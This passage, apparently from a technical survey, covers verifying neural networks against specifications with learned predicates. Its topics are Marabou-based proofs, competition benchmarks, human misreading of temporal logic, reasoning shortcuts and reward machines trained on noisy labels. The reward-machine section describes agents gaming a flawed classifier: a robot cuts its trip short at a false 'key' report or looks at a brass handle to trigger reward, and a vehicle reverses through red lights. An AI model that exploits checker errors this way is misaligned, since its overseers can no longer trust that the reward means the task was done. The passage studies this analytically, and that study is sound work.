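Xie and colleagues write such properties in NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A NESAL property consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition that must hold afterwards. With f as the driving network and g as the specification network, the stop-sign rule is

{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)

{y₂ = yes implies y₁ = decelerate}

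The first line gives both networks the same image. NESAL has no temporal operators, so the rule covers one image at a time.

To prove the rule, a solver searches for a counterexample, an image for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for every image. The property therefore holds exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Theorem 1 in the paper has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip, since an assignment that satisfies the negation is a counterexample.

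The solver needs both networks as constraints. Xie and colleagues use networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron becomes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b

if z ≤ 0 then h = 0, and if z > 0 then h = z

where h is the neuron's output. Once we know whether a neuron is on (z > 0) or off, all its constraints are linear. Joining the constraints for every neuron in f and g with "and" gives one formula that describes both networks.

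To illustrate the search, suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. Network g computes ReLU(2x − 1) and reports a stop sign if the result is at least 0.5. Network f computes ReLU(5x − 2) and decelerates if the result is at least 1.5.

| Neuron in g | Neuron in f | What a counterexample must satisfy | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | 0 ≥ 0.5 | none |
| on | off | x ≥ 0.75 and x ≤ 0.4 | none |
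| on | on | x ≥ 0.75 and x < 0.7 | none |

No case has a solution, so the rule holds for every value of x. If f computed ReLU(5x − 2.5) instead, the last row would require x ≥ 0.75 and x < 0.8, and the solver could return x = 0.77 as a counterexample.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Solvers avoid checking most cases by computing bounds. In the example, g reports a stop sign only if x ≥ 0.75. The neuron in f is always on for those values of x, so the solver can skip the case where it is off.

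Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, a solver for neural networks. The standard version accepted only one network per query, so they extended its input language to several networks, added a record of which variables belong to which network, and made it report counterexamples that involve more than one network. They left the core of the solver almost unchanged.

### 2,200 verification tasks

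The verifier was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ten classes from a collection of German traffic signs. In the table, c is a class, and ε and δ are limits that were varied in the tests.

| Property | Tasks per collection | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f outputs c | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | all proved |
| If g finds the image familiar and f outputs c, the confidence of f exceeds δ | 1,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
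| The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | 50 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The networks were tiny, and the largest pair had 210 hidden neurons in total. For the class property on traffic signs, f had 36 hidden neurons and g had 15, which already allows about two quadrillion combinations of "on" and "off". To keep the problems solvable, Xie and colleagues reduced all traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels, and the digits to 14 by 14 for the confidence property. They aimed to show that the method works, not how far it scales, and ran each task on a computer with 8 GB of memory and a 30-minute time limit.

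Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues say there were many counterexamples because they did nothing during training to make the networks satisfy the properties. That makes it surprising that every traffic-sign network satisfied the class property, which, as written, covers all possible images, including noise. They attribute this result to the images' low resolution.

Another possibility is that the specification networks rarely or never detected their class, so the property held trivially. Training can easily produce such a network if only about a tenth of the images show the class. Xie and colleagues don't report how often their specification networks detected the class, so it is unclear how much these 50 proofs establish.

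An engineer can test for this problem with a second query that searches only for an image that g classifies as "yes". If no such image exists, the original proof is vacuous. In the toy example, raising g's threshold from 0.5 to 1.1 makes the proof vacuous because g's output never exceeds 1. The rule then holds for any f, even one that never brakes. If the second query does return an image, it may still be noise, so the engineer should also measure g's recall on labelled photographs.

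### Keeping counterexamples close to real images

When a property covers all possible images, most counterexamples look like noise. Xie and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder as the specification network in the confidence property. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually well only if the image resembles its training data. The property applies to an image only if no pixel changes by more than ε in the reconstruction.

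They compared digit counterexamples found with and without this condition. They could not find any that looked close to a real digit without it, but the two examples they print with it are much more like digits. They selected the examples and did not measure the difference, so this is more an illustration than a test.

The autoencoder can also make mistakes. It has only ten hidden neurons to represent 196 pixels, so it probably reconstructs some real digits badly, and the property doesn't apply to those. It may also reconstruct some meaningless images well, which allows them as counterexamples.

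The property is also weaker than its English description, which requires f to classify familiar images "correctly with high confidence". The formula never refers to the correct class, so it can still hold if f confidently classifies every 3 as an 8.

### What a proof establishes

A proof of the stop-sign rule covers only images in which g detects a stop sign, but an engineer can combine it with g's measured recall to draw conclusions about real ones. If g detects the sign in 95% of images that contain one, the proof implies that f decelerates on at least 95% of those images.

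An engineer who has those labelled images could measure f's miss rate without a proof. The proof is more useful when someone else has measured g. For example, a testing body could evaluate one reference network on a large private collection, and each manufacturer could then prove the rule for its own driving network. The result would still hold only for the conditions in that collection, and f would have to brake for every signpost that g mistakes for a stop sign.

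A counterexample shows only that the two networks disagree, so someone has to look at the image to find out which is wrong. If the image shows a stop sign, f made the mistake, and if it shows a red balloon, g did. If the image is noise, the disagreement may never matter on the road, but it still prevents a proof.

This conflicts with the advice to train g on different data and with a different architecture, which is meant to keep f and g from failing on the same inputs. Training two networks separately does nothing to make them agree on noise, so the more independent they are, the less likely a proof over all images is to exist. An engineer could train f to agree with g everywhere, but f would then reproduce g's mistakes.

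The problem does not arise if the networks in the specification are exact. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses small networks constructed by hand to express conditions on numbers. For example, the larger of a and b equals ReLU(a − b) + b, so a few neurons can sort two inputs. A second small network then checks that the larger input does not produce the larger output, which is one form of monotonicity. A proof of this property does not depend on a trained specification network. But the method works only for conditions that someone can write down exactly, which excludes "this image shows a stop sign".

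In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) replace the separate classifiers with CLIP, a model trained on images and their descriptions. Their language, Con_spec, expresses properties in terms of concepts people understand. To check these properties, they build a map between the vision model's internal representations and CLIP's, and they demonstrate the method on an image classifier. The result of a check depends on both CLIP and the map.

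### From one image to several frames

A formula with a deadline can be rewritten without temporal operators by listing the frames it covers. Suppose f may take up to a second to react:

G(sign implies F[0,10] brake)

where "sign" means that g detects a stop sign and "brake" means that f outputs "decelerate". A violation that starts at frame 0 must satisfy

g(x₀) = yes, and f(x₀) ≠ decelerate, and f(x₁) ≠ decelerate, …, and f(x₁₀) ≠ decelerate

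This query contains one copy of g and eleven of f. With the traffic-sign networks, the number of hidden neurons rises from 51 to 411, and input values from 256 to 2,816. Writing out a whole 600-frame drive would take about 30,000 neurons, but this is unnecessary if the proof covers every possible eleven-frame sequence, because it then applies to each complete window in the drive.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query format for these solvers, allowed only one network, so users had to merge several networks into one file before checking them. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of a network, and that the deployed system does not run the merged file. Their new version allows several networks and lets users declare one a copy of another. A solver can then reuse results from one copy of f for the other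 ten. The format still has no temporal operators, so another program has to write out the property frame by frame.

Copies alone do not make the deadline useful. If nothing links the frames, the solver can choose any eleven images. Whenever it finds one image on which g detects a sign and f doesn't brake, it can repeat that image eleven times and violate the rule with the deadline too. The eleven-frame query therefore has a counterexample exactly when the one-frame query has one. In reality, the car moves closer and the sign grows, so f may brake a few frames later. To take this into account, the proof needs a model of the environment:

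next state = step(current state, output of f)

image = camera(state, surroundings)

The "step" function describes how the car moves, and engineers often have a good approximation of it. Nobody can write down the "camera" function, which renders the image, for a real road, but a trained image generator can stand in for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a generator produces the camera image for a taxiing aircraft from its position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The generator and the controller form one network with four inputs instead of one input per pixel. A proof about this network covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover snow if the generator's training data contained none.

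For rules of the form "always safe", an engineer can avoid long sequences by using induction. The engineer finds a set of safe states and proves that one step from any state in the set leads to a state that is also in the set. If the system starts in the set, it stays safe on traces of any length. In the competition's "cersyve" benchmark, each query combines the system's movement, its controller and a network that defines the safe set. These systems have two to six state variables and no camera, so a version with images would still need a generator.

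### How large the networks can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 solvers performed on 3,373 queries in the main track. The best, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. The table shows the best result for the benchmarks closest to this topic.

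| Benchmark | Input to the network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large photograph classifier (VGG16) | 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Slanted digits from a generator | an original digit and generator settings | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Taxiing aircraft with image generator | 4 numbers | 60 | 59 | 1 |
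| Obstacle images from a generator | 5 numbers | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Safe sets (cersyve) | 2 to 6 numbers | 12 | 6 | 6 |

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, far more than the networks Xie and colleagues checked. But the VGG16 queries test whether small changes to one given photograph, in some cases to only one pixel, can change its class. The traffic-sign queries are of the same kind, and for most of them the solver found a small change that made the network misclassify the image. These results don't show that a solver could handle the stop-sign rule for all photographs, even with much smaller networks.

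Current solvers do well when an engineer restricts the stop-sign rule to small changes around recorded images, but g is unnecessary there. A person can label each recorded image, and small changes to its pixels won't alter what it shows, so the engineer can prove directly that f decelerates on all slightly changed versions of an image with a stop sign. A specification network is most valuable for images far from any labelled example, where proofs are also hardest.

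Training a network to be easier to verify helps only partly. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, a classifier for small photographs labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the solver α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under tiny pixel changes for only 66.0%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but the solver reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14% of the images.

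A proof also depends on the solver and its number format. Many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds its results, so a property proved with very little margin may fail in practice. Roy and colleagues require users of the new format to permit such proofs explicitly. Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, some violated the property on one computer but not on another.

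Solvers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 solvers returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the networks on it, but has nothing to check if the solver only answers "proved". Ladner and colleagues therefore want solvers eventually to produce proofs that another program can verify.

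## What can be read from such a specification and what cannot

Researchers often call a temporal-logic specification interpretable, but a reader might want to understand three different things about it.

| What the reader wants to understand | The question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Which sequences of truth values does it accept? | Evaluate it on short traces |
| A predicate | On which images does the network make it true? | Compare the network's output with labelled images |
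| A verdict | Which frames and predicates produced it? | Look up those frames in the recording |

A reader can understand the temporal rule in such a specification without knowing when its predicates are true. For example, someone may fully understand a car's rule and still not know whether the predicate "ped" is true for a person in a wheelchair.

### What the formula makes visible

The car's rule is G(ped implies F[0,10] slow). A reviewer who thinks one second is too long can change the 10 to a 5 and re-evaluate every stored drive using the same network outputs, without retraining. The reviewer can also see what the rule leaves out, such as cyclists.

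The rule fails at a frame when "ped" is true there and "slow" is false at that frame and the next ten, so a reviewer can trace each failure to twelve truth values. In the earlier example, the reviewer opens frame 200, sees a signpost but no pedestrian, and knows that "ped" caused the false alarm. The reviewer can't tell from the twelve values why the network mistook the signpost for a person.

Suppose an engineer instead trains a single network on whole drives labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and it gives a new drive a score of 0.31. The engineer can't tell from the score what deadline the network applied, if any, or which frame lowered the score. Changing the deadline means relabelling drives and training again. A vision-language model can add reasons in words, but those reasons may not be what determined its score, whereas the twelve truth values do determine the formula's verdict.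 However, the single network can learn to penalise behaviour that nobody thought to put in a formula, such as swerving.

How easily a reader can trace a verdict also depends on how the program combines the scores. With Boolean evaluation or the minimum margin, the reader can trace the verdict to particular frames. A satisfaction probability of 0.3 over 600 frames may come from slight uncertainty about hundreds of them, so there may be no single frame worth inspecting.

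### How well people read formulas

These advantages depend on the reviewer reading the formula correctly. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested this with students of an applied logic course and researchers who had met temporal logic before. In separate tasks, participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, all about a panel of three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added people from a research symposium on finite traces and students who had learned only from a textbook.

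| Respondents | Descriptions that were wrong | Formulas that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students after four lectures | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students with only a textbook | 48% | 66% |

The questions differed between groups, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But in every group, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

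The most common writing error in the 2022 study was leaving out an "always". Without its G, the car's rule checks only frame 0, and any drive that starts on an empty road satisfies it. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, wrongly believed that "p until q" can hold even if q never happens. They would think that a robot could hold an object forever and still satisfy "stable U released", but this would violate the formula.

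Experts make such mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues, who report that people often wrote G(red) U (not red), call this formula unsatisfiable. But it holds on every trace that begins with the red light off, because "until" is satisfied at once when its right side is true.

Describing a short formula is easier than deciding whether a specification rules out everything it should. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on the second task, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw a starting position and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet the constraints" or "invalid because some plan that meets them loses".

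On average, people answered 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", even for most of the specifications whose constraints allowed a losing plan. In a safety review, that error would let a dangerous specification through. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

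Translating the symbols into indented English, or presenting the constraints as a decision tree, made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

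A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), asked 55 people in three groups to make a similar judgement with only two possible answers. One group just answered. The other two first had to draw example paths that met the constraints, and one of these was told whether its paths did.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
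| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but drawing paths took about twice as long. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the constraints they were meant to illustrate.

These two experiments don't show that people will misread the car's rule, because their specifications were several times as long (17 to 97 symbols) and most participants were new to temporal logic. But neither experiment found a significant relationship between a specification's length and accuracy, so people may misread short formulas too.

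### Finding the behaviour a formula wrongly allows

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases, meaning behaviour that only just satisfies the specification. The car's rule has an edge case that is easy to overlook. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for a whole minute, and the car drops below 20 km/h in only one frame out of every eleven. Every window of eleven frames then contains a slow frame, so the rule holds even though the car is above the limit 91% of the time. Neither the formula nor the English sentence "the car is slow within one second" requires the car to stay slow.

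One possible correction is

G(G[0,10] ped implies F[10,10] slow)

where G[0,10] ped means that "ped" is true at this frame and at each of the next ten. Whenever a pedestrian has been in view for eleven frames in a row, the car must be slow at the last of them. This matches the intention better, but it is more sensitive to classifier errors. If the network misses 5% of pedestrian frames independently, it detects all eleven with a probability of only 0.95¹¹, or 57%, and a single miss removes the obligation for that window. A reviewer who improves a formula therefore has to check again how errors in its predicates affect the verdict.

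Tools can help find such cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates an example signal that satisfies a given formula, for the user to compare with what they had in mind. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful when they formalised dangerous driving scenarios. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interactive tool to build and interpret queries about an agent's behaviour. They did significantly better than the study's benchmark for success, although some had trouble with the syntax for constraints. This result is more encouraging than those of the capture-the-flag experiments, but the task was different, since asking for examples of a behaviour doesn't require anyone to rule out every bad behaviour.

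Users can also avoid writing the formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system in which users label example traces as acceptable or not, and answer questions in ordinary language when they can. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, which makes the search practical even with millions of candidates. With learned predicates, users would have to judge the network's truth values as well as the video, because otherwise a misclassified frame could eliminate the correct formula.

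Another option is to have a language model write the formula. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, found that strong models often produce constraints similar to those of human experts, depending on how detailed the description is. Their constraints have no temporal operators, but the paper's opening example shows why someone still has to read the result. It describes a rule under which a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, and formalises it as

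(green and clear) implies forward

This formula forbids the car from waiting at a green light and allows it to drive through a red one. A safety rule would need the reverse implication, "forward implies (green and clear)".

### What a predicate's name leaves open

Bortolotti and colleagues gave the language models the name and meaning of every variable, because they wanted to study the constraints separately from the problem of connecting symbols to data. An engineer whose system uses a camera has to deal with that problem. In the car's rule, "ped" is only a label on a network's output, and the formula would work the same way if the label were "x7".

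A familiar name can make readers less careful. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the participants fell back on informal reasoning instead of following the logic. A reader who sees "ped" will probably think of pedestrians in general, not of the set of images on which one network's score exceeds 0.5.

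The set of images that satisfy a predicate depends on the labelling instructions, the training images, the network and the threshold. If the annotators did not count people on scooters as pedestrians, a rule about pedestrians may not protect them, and nothing in the formula shows this. Retraining the network can also change what the rule means without changing its text. An engineer can make the meaning easier to check by storing the labelling instructions, the network's version, the threshold and the confusion matrix with each predicate, along with images that scored just above and just below the threshold. These borderline images are especially useful because they show where the network's decision boundary lies.

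A reader can look at the reference images, which are part of a predicate's definition. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that their predicates are "not yet fully interpretable in human-understandable terms". A picture of a gripper holding a block, for example, doesn't show whether the encoder measures similarity by the grip, the block or the table behind them. The predicate's meaning also depends on how the program combines several reference images. If it uses the distance to the nearest one, an image has to resemble only one of them, whereas if it uses the distance to the farthest, the image has to resemble them all. The second predicate is much stricter, but its name can be the same.

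### Learning predicates from verdicts

In the examples so far, each predicate has had its own labelled or reference images. Labelling every predicate in every frame takes a lot of work, so some systems, such as Manginas and colleagues' automaton method, train the network only on the truth value of the whole formula. The network can then learn the wrong concepts and still predict every truth value correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

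Suppose a fixed camera films a pedestrian crossing. Let p stand for "a pedestrian is on the crossing" and q for "a vehicle is on the crossing". The rule

G not(p and q)

requires that the two are never there at the same time. An engineer has thousands of clips, each labelled only "satisfied" or "violated", and trains a network to output p and q for each frame so that the formula reproduces the labels. The table shows three things the network could learn.

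| What is on the crossing | Correct output | Swapped output | Collapsed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and vehicle | p and q | p and q | p and q |
| Pedestrian only | p | q | neither |
| Vehicle only | q | p | neither |
| Nothing | neither | neither | neither |

In all three columns, p and q are both true only in the first row, so the formula gives every clip the correct label. The swapped network labels every lone pedestrian as a vehicle. The collapsed network detects a pedestrian only when a vehicle is also present. Neither perfect accuracy on new clips nor a larger training set would reveal these mistakes.

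*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count such shortcuts. The first situation has to keep its output because it is the only one that violates the rule. Each of the other three can have any of the three outputs that don't violate the rule. That allows 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

A shortcut does no harm while the network is used only to judge this rule on similar clips, but it can cause errors when someone reads the predicates or reuses them. If the engineer puts the swapped network's p into "whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the traffic light is red", the new rule will check the light when vehicles are on the crossing. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, with a network that confuses the two. The car still stops correctly, but its explanation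 gives a red light as the reason when a pedestrian was in front of it. If the same network is then used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive at them.

They point out that shortcuts also undermine proofs that use a learned predicate, such as those of Xie and colleagues. The solver's reasoning is still correct, but it proves a property about whatever the network has learned to classify as a pedestrian, not necessarily about actual pedestrians.

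### When the labels are enough

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the formula, the situations in the training data, the functions the network can learn and the training objective. For the crossing, we can count the wrong mappings that are possible with different labels.

| What the engineer has | Wrong mappings that fit every label |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on the rule, but no clips with an empty crossing | 35 |
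| Verdicts on the rule | 26 |
| Verdicts, and whether each clip ever shows a pedestrian | 3 |
| Verdicts, and whether each clip ever shows a pedestrian or ever shows a vehicle, as two separate labels | 0 |

These counts hold if the network classifies each frame separately and some clips show the same situation throughout. Adding two labels per clip, each recording whether the clip satisfies a simple formula such as F p, removes every shortcut here and takes far less work than labelling every frame.

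Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem about when a count of zero shortcuts is enough to ensure that a network learns the intended predicates. It assumes that each image determines the true predicates and that these determine the label. It also assumes that a network can't raise its confidence in a label by splitting its probability between outputs that lead to different labels, which holds for standard probabilistic methods. Under these conditions, if there are no shortcuts of the kind in the table, any network that fits the labels as well as possible learns the intended predicates on the situations covered by the training data. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't give the number of clips an engineer needs to collect.

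Another remedy is to restrict what the network can learn. In a task discussed by Marconato and colleagues, a network reads two handwritten bits, and the label records only whether they differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts. If a single smaller network reads the bits one at a time, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. Separating the inputs is harder for the crossing, because the pedestrian and the vehicle appear in the same image.

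Other remedies are to change the formula, add a few labelled examples of each concept, or train the network to reconstruct the image from its predicates. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without much labelling remains an open problem. They also cite work by Takemura and colleagues (2026) on a simple test for ambiguity. If swapping two concept values turns one mapping that fits the labels into another that also fits, the labels can't identify the right one. Passing the test doesn't prove there are no shortcuts.

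An engineer who can't remove the shortcuts can at least detect them by comparing several networks that all fit the labels. When a lone pedestrian is on the crossing, the correct network outputs p and the one that swaps p and q outputs q. This disagreement shows that the labels don't determine what p means. The engineer should check the specification against each network's outputs separately, because averaging the outputs first would suggest a possible violation in a frame that is safe according to both networks.

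LASER, a method first published in 2023, learns from video captions. A language model converts each caption into a temporal formula about objects, their properties and their relations. A network then learns to recognise these by training until each video satisfies the formula from its own caption better than the formulas from other captions. Captions are easy to collect, and a word such as "pedestrian" appears in them in many combinations, which rules out many shortcuts that a single rule would allow. But captions can't separate concepts that always occur together. If open umbrellas and rain are always mentioned in the same captions, the network can swap the two and still match every caption. A few dozen labelled frames for each predicate would be enough to detect a complete swap.

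### Level 4 out of 7

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a safety specification, a model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The paper grades specifications from 0 to 7 and puts logical formulas over uninterpreted neural components at level 4, above hand-written specifications of limited properties and below specifications that people have fully audited.

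The main argument for this order is coverage. A formula with learned predicates can refer to things that nobody can define by hand, such as pedestrians, injuries or consent, and people can still review its logical structure. Engineers can also test each predicate separately and replace a bad one, which is impossible with a single network that scores everything. It also makes sense to rank these formulas below audited specifications, because nobody has established what their neural components mean.

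A specification that covers more does not necessarily deserve more trust. A hand-written rule about radar distance may protect pedestrians only indirectly, but its verdicts can be nearly always right. The car's rule raises a false alarm on almost every fast drive along an empty road, so the hand-written rule's verdicts should often be trusted more.

Learned predicates also make the other two parts of the guarantee harder to build. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a rule about distance, the model has to predict positions, but for "ped" it also has to predict camera images. Predicting images is also an obstacle for proofs over several frames.

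Level 4 also groups together components of different quality. One "ped" predicate may come from a detector that an independent laboratory has tested on thousands of labelled images from the same roads, and another from a network trained only on verdicts, which may have swapped pedestrians and vehicles. The studies of formula reading raise a similar doubt about the logical part, since a formula that people can audit may still contain an error that every reviewer missed.

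Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when a single one is hard to get right. For the car, this could mean evaluating the same rule with several pedestrian detectors and investigating every disagreement. This would help expose a predicate with an unusual meaning, but not a mistake that all the detectors share.

The ranking is therefore a reasonable measure of what a specification can express, but a poor guide to how far to trust its verdicts. To judge trustworthiness, a regulator would do better to grade the formula and each predicate separately, and to limit the overall grade according to the weakest predicate that could hide a violation. The grade of the car's rule would then depend mainly on how often its detector misses pedestrians.

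## Training or planning against the specification

A monitor checks behaviour that another program has already chosen, so it encounters the classifier's errors only by chance. When a formula is the goal of a learning system, those errors affect what the system does. A robot can learn to repeat any behaviour that makes the classifier report success, even when the report is wrong. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted score has the same weakness, although it doesn't learn.

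The classifier errors that benefit a learner depend on the predicate's polarity in the specification. The learner benefits from false positives on a predicate with positive polarity, such as "the robot has reached the charger", and from false negatives on one with negative polarity, such as "the light is red".

### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton that reads the predicates' truth values at each step and outputs a reward when it moves from one state to another. Its state records how much of the task is complete. This matters when the reward depends on what the robot did earlier, which the current camera image may not show. The labelling function maps the world to truth values, and with learned predicates it consists of trained networks.

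Suppose a robot stands at a door that opens freely from the inside but locks behind the robot. The robot must get the key and then open the door, which is written F(key and F open). A network predicts "key" (the robot is holding the key) from the camera image, and an exact sensor detects when the door opens. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the reward machine gives rewards as follows.

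| State | Report | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | key | Has key | 1 |
| No key | door open | Failed | 0 |
| Has key | door open | Done | 1 |

No transition leads back from "has key" to "no key", so one false detection moves the machine to "has key" permanently. The key is 45 steps away, so the round trip takes 90 steps. If the network never misses the key but falsely detects it in 1% of frames, independently, the chance of at least one false detection in 90 frames is about 60%. The next table compares four things the robot could do.

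| Behaviour | Average steps | Reward the machine pays | Reward if "key" were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key and return | 90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Set off, but turn back at the first report of a key | 73 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| Wait at the door for a false report | 100 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Look at a brass door handle that the network mistakes for a key | 2 | 1.98 | −0.02 |

Even if the network's errors are random, a robot that turns back the first time the network reports the key earns more reward than one that always fetches it, although it leaves without the key 36% of the time. The brass handle is a worse problem because it causes a false positive every time the robot views it from the right angle. The network's average false positive rate could still be 1%, since few ordinary images show the handle from that angle.

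### Treating progress as hidden

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, treat the problem as decision-making under partial observation. The full state consists of the state of the world and the state of the reward machine, and the agent cannot observe the machine's state because it depends on the correct labels. The agent has to estimate its own progress, and there are three ways to do this:

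- Thresholding rounds each predicate to true or false and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every new report as fresh evidence, like the automaton calculation for satisfaction probabilities.
- State prediction trains a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, to estimate the machine's state directly from the history of observations and actions.

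Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, tested all three in larger experiments. In a mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In Traffic Light, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera has to collect a package and return without running a red light. In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure three chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen.

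| Task | Thresholding | Independent belief updating | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs up pyrite and delivers it | digs repeatedly in the same cell | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | often stays outside | does the chores |

The vehicle can't detect the light when reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding never registers a violation.

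Belief updating fails for the mining robot because it treats repeated reports about one cell as independent, which they are not. If a cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, the belief is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, although the correct probability is still 0.3. In Kitchen, ten steps outside the door raise the belief that a given chore is done from 33% to 98%. The belief that all three chores are done is then about 95%, but the correct figure is under 4%.

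Belief updating also can't correct an earlier estimate when better evidence arrives. If the key robot has a 50% belief in "has key" and then sees the key still hanging on its hook, the belief should drop to zero. But the machine has no transition back to "no key", so the belief stays at 50%. A network that predicts the machine's state from the whole history can revise its estimate.

State prediction performed about as well as an agent that was given the correct labels in every task, including one with a simulated robot car. A recurrent policy that did not use the reward machine made little progress. However, the predictor must be trained on data with correct machine states (2,000 episodes per task in these experiments, apart from the simple mining grid), and each new formula requires a new predictor. A general-purpose model is easier to obtain. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o's image labels were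 nearly as useful as those of a network trained for the task, but they still have to be processed by thresholding or belief updating, which have their own weaknesses.

In all these experiments, the reward during training came from the correct labels. The classifier's errors distorted only the agent's estimate of its progress, and that was enough to produce the failures in the table. In the key example, the reward comes from the classifier, so the agent also has a direct incentive to cause errors.

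### Learning the machine from noisy reports

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROB-IRM, which learns a reward machine while the agent trains, so an engineer doesn't need to start with one. It turns each predicate's reported value into a probability, then uses those probabilities to sample several possible versions of every trace. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a short machine that explains most of these versions. When the machine's state estimates too often disagree with how episodes ended, ILASP learns a new machine. The method assumes that a supervisor can always tell whether an episode ended in success or failure.

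When an object is rare, like pedestrians on a quiet road, even a good sensor's detections can have a low probability of being correct. If two of the 108 cells in an office grid contain a coffee machine, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present, a detection of coffee has only a 65% chance of being correct.

The 2024 experiments used this grid, called OfficeWorld, with tasks such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office. When only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, agents mostly did as well as those with a handwritten machine, even when half of that sensor's reports were false. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with coffee and mail, and the two noisiest versions of a task requiring four visits in order. With noise in every sensor, the practical limit was about 75% correct reports. At 50%, training did not finish within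 24 hours.

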